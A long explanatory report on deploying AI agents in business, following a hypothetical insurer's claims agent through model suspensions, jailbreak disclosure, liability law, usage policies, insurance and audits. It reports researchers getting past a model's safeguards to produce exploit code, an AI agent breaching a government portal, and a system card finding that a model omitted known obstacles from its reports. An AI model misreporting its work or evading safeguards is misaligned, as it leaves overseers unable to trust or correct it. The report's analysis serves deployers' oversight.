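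Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that incident reports must be prompt, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these points, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. As of September, the Australian government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards before the end of the year. It also set up a group to look for gaps in the law on reporting. Sending reports to the right place should be the easiest of Charlton's conditions to meet, since it mostly requires labs and large organisations to agree in advance on whom to call.

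### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Bailey's worry about a kill switch became a practical problem when Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, which it had released on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer.

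This was the first known case in which the United States used export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Using their method, they got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

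According to Anthropic, the shutdown prevented very little, because every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that finding. But the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders have little evidence to weigh against the company's account.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms the next day, about 18 days after switching it off. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement between the company and the administration as a "fragile truce". Customers who used the model through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft waited longer.

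At our insurer's hypothetical 2,000 claims a day, the suspension would have affected 24,000 claims over 12 working days. Few real businesses were probably hit this hard, because hardly any would rely on a three-day-old model to process claims, and older Claude models stayed available throughout. The same order would do far more damage if companies had relied on the model for a year.

The suspension may have affected some businesses that never chose Fable 5. Software often requests a model through an alias, a name such as "latest" that points to the newest version. A company using such an alias could have moved to Fable 5 on Tuesday and lost it on Friday. National Law Review advises companies to check their aliases, routing rules and fallbacks for any that still lead to a suspended model.

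Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic added to block the reported technique. It does so in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. A business that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had reason to test it again in July, since some answers might now come from Opus 4.8.

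Labs also withdraw models for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from some products as a product decision. It also notified Cursor, the maker of the coding agent in the PocketOS incident, that its access would end, a commercial decision that followed SpaceX's purchase of Cursor. The loss may look the same to the customer in each case, but the warning it can reasonably expect depends on the reason. A lab can promise months of notice when it retires an old model or ends a business relationship, because it chooses the date. Anthropic could not warn its customers in advance on 12 June because it had no notice itself.

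Emergency shutdowns may become more common. Tam notes that bipartisan US bills would require mechanisms to suspend or shut down potentially dangerous AI systems, though none has become law. A sensible version would let the lab or the government stop one function, or one group of users, before stopping the whole model. Anthropic's eventual fix did roughly this by blocking one kind of request and letting the rest of the business continue. To limit a shutdown in this way, a lab needs to know beforehand which customers run hospitals or payment systems, so that it can spare them. It also needs to be able to identify foreign nationals if only they are to lose access, because otherwise it has to cut off everyone.

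### How much should a lab tell its customers?

Labs have a good reason to withhold some information. If a lab emailed thousands of customers a description of a jailbreak it had not yet fixed, some attackers would soon get it too. Labs also have a self-interested reason, because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report may reveal what failed and when the company knew, which a plaintiff or prosecutor could use. He cites research from the think tank GovAI that recommends finding ways to encourage early and frank reports.

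But the security argument has limits. It hardly applies to the Medicare incident, since telling Services Australia about a hole in its own website would have helped it fix the problem. Even when the problem is a jailbreak, customers usually don't need to know how to carry it out. Our insurer would need to know which versions of the model are affected, what the model might do, and whether to reduce the agent's permissions until the lab fixes the problem. A warning could include all of that and still be of little use to an attacker.

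This suggests disclosing in stages, as software companies have long done with security flaws. On the first day, the lab would tell any victim what it knows and send a short warning to customers whose uses are at risk. It would give the technical details in confidence to those who can act on them, such as cloud hosts. After fixing the problem, it would publish a fuller account. The early warnings will sometimes be wrong because the investigation has barely begun, and a business that shuts down its agent over a false alarm loses money.

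Labs would also need to agree on which problems deserve a warning. A message about every minor jailbreak would soon teach customers to ignore them all. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners that could help. It rates a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack;
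- how easily someone else could find it.

Anthropic proposes using the ratings to decide how fast to respond, but they could also guide how widely to share a warning. If a technique is already circulating online, keeping it secret mostly leaves customers uninformed. If it is severe and very hard to discover, the lab has a strong case for withholding the details until it has a fix. SAFA's planned incident-reporting rules would be a natural place for such a scale.

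For the confidential stage, labs need a group they can trust with the details, and some large deployers are already organising one. In July 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, began calling other chief executives to recruit them to an effort built on the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which his bank helped to found. *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (Almazora, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the effort aims for a common understanding of how companies use AI, what risks it creates and what safeguards it needs. Recent cyberattacks on American water systems had made the companies keener to share information.

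Almazora writes that the alliance had drawn more than 40 companies, whereas NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan's Dimon Rallies 40+ Firms Against AI Risks* says only that the organisers had contacted them. The weaker claim is safer because the alliance had published no results by early August. It intends to be a platform for sharing information and responding to incidents, and to work with federal officials. Gold Eagle, a separate government programme that also began in July, brings together federal agencies, infrastructure operators and AI developers to share information about risks that advanced models uncover.

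JPMorgan Chase belongs to both the alliance and the Deployer Council, and the two efforts complement each other. The council wants a say in the rules, while the alliance could pass on warnings whatever the rules are. But the alliance can't force a lab to tell it anything. It also recruits from banking, energy, telecommunications and similar industries, so a small insurer or an online shop would probably hear nothing until the public stage. Warning only large companies early would also give them an advantage over smaller competitors, which is a good reason to keep the confidential stage short.

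### Fixed versions, notice periods and fallbacks

A customer can avoid some surprises by using a fixed version, which means its software requests one dated release of a model rather than an alias. The insurer then decides when to move to a new release and can test it on old claims first. But other things that affect the agent's behaviour can still change. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 works alongside the model, so a customer could have kept the same model and still had more requests refused. The contract would also need to cover changes to such filters, at least by requiring the lab to announce them.

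Customers should not want every change delayed. If a lab finds that a model follows instructions hidden in photographs, the insurer is better off with an immediate fix than with six months of stability. A reasonable clause would let the lab make urgent security changes at once if it tells customers the same day, and would require advance notice of other changes.

The right notice period depends on how long the customer takes to replace a model. Suppose the insurer needs three weeks to test a new model on past claims, two to adjust its instructions and one to train its reviewers. If the lab gives 30 days' notice, the insurer will be 12 days short. It could ask for 90 days, or do some of the work in advance by keeping a second model ready.

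A second model also helps when there is no notice, provided it stays available. During the suspension of Fable 5, a customer could have switched to Claude Opus 4.8 without changing supplier. That would not help if Anthropic's whole service failed, or if the government's order had covered all its models. A model from another lab gives wider protection but costs more to prepare. If the insurer rents both models through the same cloud host, a failure at the host can still make both unavailable.

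The insurer's planned fallback for its claims department is of little use until someone has tested it. The insurer could send 20 of its 2,000 daily claims through the second model all year, with a person checking the results. This would quickly reveal a broken connection, an expired password or a letter in the wrong format. Twenty claims a day are too few to detect a small rise in wrongful refusals, so before relying on the second model for all claims, the insurer would also want to run it on several thousand old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows.

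## Who answers in law and contract when a deployment causes harm?

Suppose the insurer's AI agent refuses a valid £9,000 claim for a flooded kitchen, and the reviewer doesn't notice the mistake. The claimant has a contract with the insurer but not with the lab, and the insurer owes her the money whether a person or a frontier model misread the policy. She doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless.

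It is harder to say what the insurer owes beyond the £9,000 and whether it can pass any of that cost up the supply chain. The answers differ between Europe and the United States, but in both, most of the liability stays with the business that made the decision.

### The airline and its chatbot

The airline in CoSAI's example of a misleading chatbot was Air Canada. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on its website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused him a refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

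In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

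The decision does not bind other courts. The tribunal found against Air Canada even though the airline gave it no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. It asked what the airline had done to check the answers its customers received. If the insurer's agent wrongly told a customer that her policy covered floods, a court that followed this reasoning would ask what the insurer had done to check the agent's answers.

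### Workday's defence

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a software vendor is blaming its customers, whereas Air Canada tried to blame its software. Workday sells personnel software with features that screen job applicants. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Derek Mobley says employers using these tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours of his application. He and other applicants are suing Workday rather than the employers, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

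Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 because Mobley had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law. In July 2024 she let an amended version proceed on the different theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Proskauer's *Job Applicants Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024) explains that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting candidates or advancing them to interview.

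In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she let claims under California's employment law continue, even though many of the plaintiffs live and applied for jobs outside California. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California.

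On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes, which could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from the nearly 500 that did not.

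That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence. A useful comparison would need the rate at which each kind of employer rejected older applicants. The point about missing evidence is stronger, since an applicant usually can't tell whether software scored her, and the records that would show it belong to Workday and the employers.

Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has decided only which claims may continue, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Even if the plaintiffs won on every claim, the employers could still be liable, since an agent's liability normally adds to the employer's rather than replacing it. The ruling would also be hard to extend to a frontier lab, because Workday sold features for screening applicants, whereas a lab that rents out a general model is further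 removed from the hiring decision. The insurer would also struggle to use the ruling against its own vendor, because it rests on employment statutes that make an employer's agents liable.

### What EU law asks of each company

The EU AI Act divides duties between companies before any harm occurs. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on those models. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, the form and maximum size of its inputs, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data.

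The annex does not require error rates for any particular job. The insurer would learn how much text the model can read at once, but not how often it misreads an exclusion clause in a home insurance policy.

A customer can also become a provider. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties for a high-risk system to a company that puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The third is the easiest to do by accident. If the insurer's personnel department started using a general office assistant to rank job applicants, the insurer would become the provider of a high-risk hiring system and would have to manage its risks, document it and assess its conformity. The original supplier must help with these duties unless it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

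The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that a customer who further trains a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if that training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original is a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations.

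The insurer's fine-tuning would fall far below this threshold. If it trained a trillion-parameter model three times over on 10,000 claims letters averaging 500 words, the model would process about 21 million tokens, or word fragments. That would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, using the usual estimate of six per parameter per token, which is less than 1/25,000 of the threshold. Fine-tuning can still change how a model behaves, as the experiments with insecure code showed, so a threshold based on the amount of training is a poor guide to its effects.

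Article 26 contains the duties most relevant to deployers, and it applies only to high-risk systems. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

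Article 26 probably doesn't cover the insurer's claims agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not claims. The article will therefore apply to a life insurer that uses AI to set a premium but apparently not to a home insurer that uses AI to refuse a £9,000 payment, even though the refusal may well matter more to the claimant than the premium did.

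The Omnibus, a 2026 law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules by more than a year, so even the companies that Article 26 covers have more time to comply.

| Date | What applies in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for new general-purpose models |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market after this date |
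| 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and pricing life insurance |
| 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices |

Older law fills some of the gap. EU data protection law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision when a lender relied heavily on it. The insurer therefore can't rely on an employee's approval of each refusal if she nearly always follows the agent. EU insurance law also requires sound governance of every important process,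 and in August 2025 the supervisor EIOPA issued an opinion on how this applies to AI systems below the high-risk level.

### Injuries, property and lost money

The new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took all reasonable care. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too.

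Suppose the insurer's agent tells the claimant that it is safe to switch the electricity back on in her flooded kitchen, and she gets a severe shock. If the advice came from a defect in the agent, she could claim against the insurer, which built it. She could also claim against the lab if a defect in the model caused the agent's defect. Neither company could use a contract to exclude its liability to her. If the technical evidence is too complex for her to prove her case fully, a court may presume part of it.

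The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. A claimant who loses £9,000 to a wrongful refusal gets nothing under the directive, even if she also spends months in a damp house, because the loss comes from the refusal to pay. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

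### American law on decisions

Colorado has the broadest American law on automated decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. It applies to technology that materially influences a decision about someone's job, home, loan, education, healthcare or insurance, and expressly includes "claims adjudication". The law deals with how a business uses the technology, whereas most state AI laws, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) points out, concern either the safety of frontier models or particular products such as companion chatbots.

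From 1 January 2027, a business must tell people that it uses such a system. If the result goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's part in it. It must keep records for three years. It must also offer a "meaningful human review" as far as this is commercially reasonable, and under the rules Colorado adopted on 19 November, a business that declines to offer a review must support its reasons with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

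Under the act, a review is meaningful only if the reviewer is trained, has the power to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence, and does not default to the system's answer. An employee who spends six minutes reading the agent's summary and never opens the policy would fail this test.

But most of the act does not bind the insurer when it handles claims. Colorado already has a statute that bars insurers from discriminating unfairly through algorithms, and an insurer subject to it counts as complying with the new act in its insurance business. The new duties do apply when the insurer hires staff. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, objects that many of the organisations likely to make such decisions are exempt. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so people cannot sue under it.

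The parts of the act that divide responsibility between developers and deployers could matter more in the long run. A developer must tell deployers its system's intended uses and known limitations, give them instructions for human review, and notify them of material updates. If someone wins a discrimination case under existing state law, the court divides the fault between the developer and the deployer. If damages were $100,000 and a lender using the system were 70 per cent at fault, the lender would normally pay $70,000 and the developer $30,000. The act voids contract clauses that would make one of them cover the other's own discrimination, so Holland & Knight (2026) advise companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

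A frontier lab may escape this division of liability. A developer shares liability only if the customer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. A company isn't a developer if its general-purpose component ends up in a decision system without the company's actual knowledge. The act also leaves out some general chatbots if nobody markets them for consequential decisions and a usage policy forbids that use. A lab can thus reduce its legal exposure by forbidding the use in its own policy. A lender that builds its own loan agent on such a model could have no developer to share the $100,000 with.

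The start date for enforcement is uncertain. xAI, which signed the White House Accord, is suing to stop the act, and the US Justice Department has joined the litigation. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), which puts the deadline at about 17 December. The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that a court order bars the attorney general from acting on violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. A business that ignored the act in January might therefore never be penalized for it, but that depends on when the court rules.

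California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which also apply from 1 January 2027, are narrower. They focus on technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. The Legal 500 lists employment, housing and financial services among the areas they cover, but not insurance.

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom also signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), from 1 July 2027 an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone must have a person corroborate the decision, using the underlying information or other evidence such as personnel records. The employee must receive a written notice that says so. The employer can't use any output that the person can't corroborate. The law is therefore narrower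 than the ban on AI firing people that news reports generally describe. An earlier bill, vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion.

### Rules that never mention a model

Most American states prohibit insurers from refusing claims without a reasonable investigation. In many states, policyholders can also sue over a refusal in bad faith and recover more than the policy would have paid. If an insurer knew its AI agent wrongly refused 800 claims a month and decided to review only a quarter of the refusals, a claimant's lawyer would want to show the jury that decision.

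The families of elderly patients are suing UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleging that it used an algorithm in place of doctors to cut off payment for nursing care. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims but let them proceed with those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The contract claim is based partly on the plan documents, which told members that clinical staff and doctors would decide. An insurer that promises customers a human decision should therefore make sure they get one.

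Some newer sector rules require a qualified person to make the decision. Since January 2025, California has not allowed health insurers to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary based on an algorithm alone. A doctor or another licensed professional has to decide. AB 1979, signed in 2026, bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. A law from the 1970s requires American lenders to give applicants the reasons for refusing credit, so a lender that cannot extract reasons from its model will have trouble complying.

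### What the labs' contracts require

A lab governs its customers directly through its usage policy and commercial terms. Each lab writes these documents itself, and none of the shared commitments prescribes their contents. Even so, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all restrict automated decisions about insurance.

| Lab and version of its policy | Rule that would apply to the claims agent |
|---|---|
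| Anthropic, September 2025 | For consumer-facing uses in insurance, including claims processing, a qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final, and the customer must disclose that it used AI |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | No automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, without human review |
| Google, December 2024 | No automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in high-risk areas, including insurance, without human supervision |

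The differences matter when the insurer sets its limits. Under Google's wording, the agent could pay a £500 claim on its own, because the payment doesn't harm anyone's rights. OpenAI's wording probably allows it too, if £500 is not high-stakes. Anthropic's wording has no exception for small sums or decisions in the customer's favour, so an automatic payment followed by a letter to the customer could break Anthropic's policy.

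An insurer that reviews only a quarter or half of its refusals to save money would struggle to show that it complies with any of the three policies. The unreviewed refusals would probably breach Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules. Under Google's, the insurer could at least argue that checking a sample counts as supervision. On this one point, a usage policy is stricter than the AI Act.

But these rules protect the claimant only indirectly, because she is not a party to the contract and cannot enforce it. The lab can suspend the insurer, but only if it finds out about the breach, which is unlikely on a service like Bedrock. The policies also leave the quality of the review almost entirely to the customer, with no way to detect a qualified reviewer who misses half the errors.

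At the end of 2025, the three labs' standard commercial terms had much in common. Each lab agreed to defend business customers against certain claims that its service or outputs infringed someone's intellectual property. None promised that the outputs would be accurate. All three generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months and excluded most indirect losses, such as lost profits. Labs revise these terms often, so the version in the customer's own contract is the one that applies.

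The cap is small compared with the harm an agent can do. Suppose the insurer pays a lab £400,000 a year, and its reviewers miss 160 wrongly refused claims a month. The insurer can't recover the claims themselves from the lab, because it owed that money anyway. But if each refusal costs it another £1,500 in interest, compensation and legal fees, the extra cost is £2.88 million a year. Even if the insurer proved that the model was entirely to blame and that these losses were not "indirect", it would recover at most 14 per cent of the extra cost.

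### Cover for AI mistakes

A business that can't pass its losses to the lab may try to insure them, but its liability policy may exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI by the policyholder.

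These exclusions affect different harms. General liability insurance mainly pays for injuries and damaged property, so Verisk's clauses could leave the insurer without cover for the claimant's electric shock. They would make little difference to the refused £9,000, because general liability policies don't normally cover bad claims decisions. Professional liability insurance might, but an exclusion like Berkley's could remove that cover. Policies that don't mention AI are not necessarily safer, because the parties may dispute their meaning after a loss.

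Businesses can also buy specialist cover. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling a policy backed by Lloyd's underwriters that can pay when an AI system performs worse than expected. To claim, a buyer needs a record of how the system performed before. For example, an insurer that bought such a policy but had never counted its AI agent's wrongful refusals would struggle to show that they had increased.

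### The lab's good conduct as evidence

Suppose the lab has done everything it agreed to, including publishing its safety framework, and its auditor has found no fault with its controls. That does not affect the £9,000, because the insurer must pay a valid claim however careful anyone was. It would not help much in a discrimination case either, because American law often looks at a practice's effect on a protected group, and having taken care is then no defence. Senate Bill 26-189 provides that even compliance with the act is no defence under other laws, so compliance with a voluntary standard is unlikely to be one.

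Negligence depends on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and courts accept common industry practice as evidence of that but don't treat it as decisive. The classic American example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners liable because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A lab that meets every shared standard could also be held liable if the standards omit an obvious safeguard.

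Evidence of care also has to concern the company whose conduct is in question and the kind of harm that occurred. The Accord's controls cover what a lab does to prevent cyberattacks or loss of control, so they provide almost no evidence that the insurer took care over a claim for a flooded kitchen. The insurer could cite them as some evidence that it chose its supplier sensibly, but a court would soon turn to how the insurer tested the agent on claims and whether its reviewers opened the policies.

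The lab's record would be more relevant if the failure began in the model. Suppose the agent exceeded a clear payment limit, and the lab had seen the same fault in testing. A court dividing the blame might ask whether the lab had followed the practices its competitors accept, and departing from them could count against the lab. The contractual cap might still limit what the insurer could recover.

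The insurer can also make a shared standard binding on the lab by writing it into their contract. The lab could promise to follow the Accord, to tell the insurer if its auditor finds a serious fault, and to accept a higher cap on its liability for losses caused by a breach. A lab might agree to this for a customer like JPMorgan Chase, but a small insurer would probably have to accept the lab's standard terms.

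## What can audits and certificates prove to a buyer?

If a lab promises in a contract to follow a shared standard and breaks that promise, the insurer can sue, but it first has to find out about the breach. An audit or certificate could help, depending on what the assessor examined.

| What the assessor examines | Example | What the insurer could learn about wrongly refused claims |
|---|---|---|
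| How a company manages its AI | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Whether the company has a procedure for finding and correcting errors |
| How a model performs on tests | System card, or an evaluation by an outside body | How often the model errs on the test's questions, which are probably not about claims |
| Whether safeguards work | The Accord's external auditor | Very little, because the lab's safeguards address other harms |
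| How a finished system performs in use | A test of the insurer's own agent on its own claims | How many valid claims the agent refuses, and why |

### From paperwork to working systems

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires a company to have an AI policy, put people in charge of it, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and correct what goes wrong. A certification body reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company follows them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year.

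The standard sets no maximum error rate for any task. Our insurer could earn the certificate even if its agent wrongly refused 800 claims a month, as long as the insurer monitored the errors, recorded why it tolerated them and followed its own procedures. Each certificate also has a stated scope, which may cover only one of a software vendor's products.

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in January 2025. Eighteen months later, one of its models sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, and Anthropic took about two months to notice. The certificate can still be correct, since even a well-managed company has failures, but a buyer would be wrong to treat it as evidence of how the model behaves.

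System cards and external evaluations give more direct evidence about a model. The lab writes the system card and chooses most of its tests, so it has some room to pick flattering ones. An outside evaluator can reduce that problem. In October 2026, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale developed it with CAISI, the US government's testing body, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which usually answered even questions they recognised as potentially dangerous.

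Scale kept the questions private so that no model could learn them in training, which makes the scores easier to trust than those on a public test. But Scale is not wholly separate from the industry it tests, since Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. A chemistry score also doesn't help an insurer predict how a model will interpret an exclusion clause.

The Accord's auditor would mainly examine whether a lab's safeguards work. Under SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing computer service providers, a Type 1 report covers whether safeguards were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. An auditor hired in December 2026 will not have watched a lab's filters for six months by January 2027, so a buyer should ask whether an early report covers only their design.

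Some certificates already cover safeguards around agents. Airia (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced in August that its product conforms to a specification governed by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The specification requires the product to intercept every action an agent attempts and check it against the customer's policy before the action takes effect. The product can then allow, deny, change or delay the action, or ask for stronger authorisation, and it keeps a signed record of each decision.

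A gateway like this could enforce the insurer's £500 payment limit. But if an employee entered the limit as £5,000 by mistake, the gateway would enforce that just as reliably, and its certificate would remain valid.

Evidence about finished systems is the scarcest. The EU's conformity assessment for high-risk systems comes closest to providing it, but probably doesn't apply to a home insurer's claims agent. Dawson (2026), in *Armilla Joins Global Consortium Building Industry Certification Standards for AI Systems*, explains why this matters to Armilla, a Canadian company that insures AI performance. To set a price, an underwriter has to estimate how likely each kind of failure is and how much it would cost. Dawson argues that these estimates have to come from evidence of how the system behaves in use, not from benchmark scores or governance policies. Armilla benefits if businesses buy more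 assessments, but it loses money if it accepts a misleading one, so it has a better reason than most to want accurate evidence.

### Reading one sentence of a system card

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation of a frontier model should disclose, including the system tested, the tools and software around it, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. A buyer can ask for the same details about a lab's own claims.

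OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi, reports that the model was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra.

| Detail | What the finding covers | What the insurer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with GPT-6 Astra | Which of the two its agent actually uses |
| Configuration | The quoted words don't specify the tools or instructions | How the model behaves with the insurer's own prompt, database and permissions |
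| Test | OpenAI's own alignment testing; the quoted words give no rate | How often the agent leaves out obstacles in claims work |
| Date | November 2026; OpenAI released the model on the 17th | Whether OpenAI has since changed the model, its filters or the system card |

The last check is worth making because OpenAI corrected the system card for GPT-6 Astra six days after publishing it.

The insurer can conclude that OpenAI saw this behaviour get worse between the two releases. The finding is fairly credible because publishing it doesn't help OpenAI commercially. It also gives the insurer good reason not to accept the agent's statement "I checked all the documents" as proof that it did. But the insurer can't tell from this how often its own agent will omit something. It also can't tell whether another lab's model would be better, because a lab that never tested for this fault would have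 no bad results to publish.

The insurer could test the agent on 300 old claims, adding an obstacle to each, such as a photograph that won't open or an invoice with its second page missing. It would count how often the agent met the obstacle but left it out of its report. If that never happened, the insurer could be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate for obstacles like these was below 1 per cent. Even so, if a tenth of its 40,000 monthly claims contained such an obstacle, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 40 misleading reports a month.

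Comparing the two versions takes more work. If one omitted 5 per cent of obstacles and the other 8 per cent, the insurer would need roughly 1,000 test claims per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A small insurer could not easily run that many, which is one reason to want evidence that businesses can share.

### How Appia would pass evidence along

The Appia Foundation aims to make evidence reusable between companies. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software and standards projects, launched it on 17 June 2026. According to Linux Foundation (2026), the 13 initial members included:

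- OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and the chip designer Arm;
- industrial and payment companies: Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens;
- Nemko, which tests and certifies products, Naaia, which sells compliance software, and Armilla.

Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not on the list.

Appia plans two layers of specifications. "Requirements and Guidance" would state what a company has to do, and "Assessment Enablement" would state how an assessor checks it. For example, the first might require a company to manage risks for as long as it uses an AI system, and the second might list the records and tests that count as proof.

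Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia compte imposer ses règles au marché de l'IA* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company trains the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the personnel system, and the employer's staff configure it. If a rejected candidate asks how the tool reached its decision, it is unclear which of the four should answer.

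Under Appia's plan, each company would demonstrate conformity only for the part it controls, and the next company could rely on that evidence. For our insurer's agent, the lab might supply evidence about the model, and the cloud host about how it isolates customers' data. The insurer would not repeat that work, but would still have to account for its own instructions, permissions and reviewers. Nemko Digital (2026), part of Appia founding member Nemko, stresses that conformity would be "a technical result, not a legal status". Meeting a specification would not by itself satisfy the AI Act or a contract.

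Appia has made less visible progress than it planned. According to Nemko Digital, it planned to release the full white paper and detailed specifications in August, a webinar and newsletter in September, and to hold an event in October or November. The foundation has gained members since its launch, including the security company OPAQUE (2026) in July. But news coverage up to early December contains no sign that the detailed specifications have been published. If a supplier describes its product as "Appia-conformant" before they are, the buyer should ask to see the document it conforms to.

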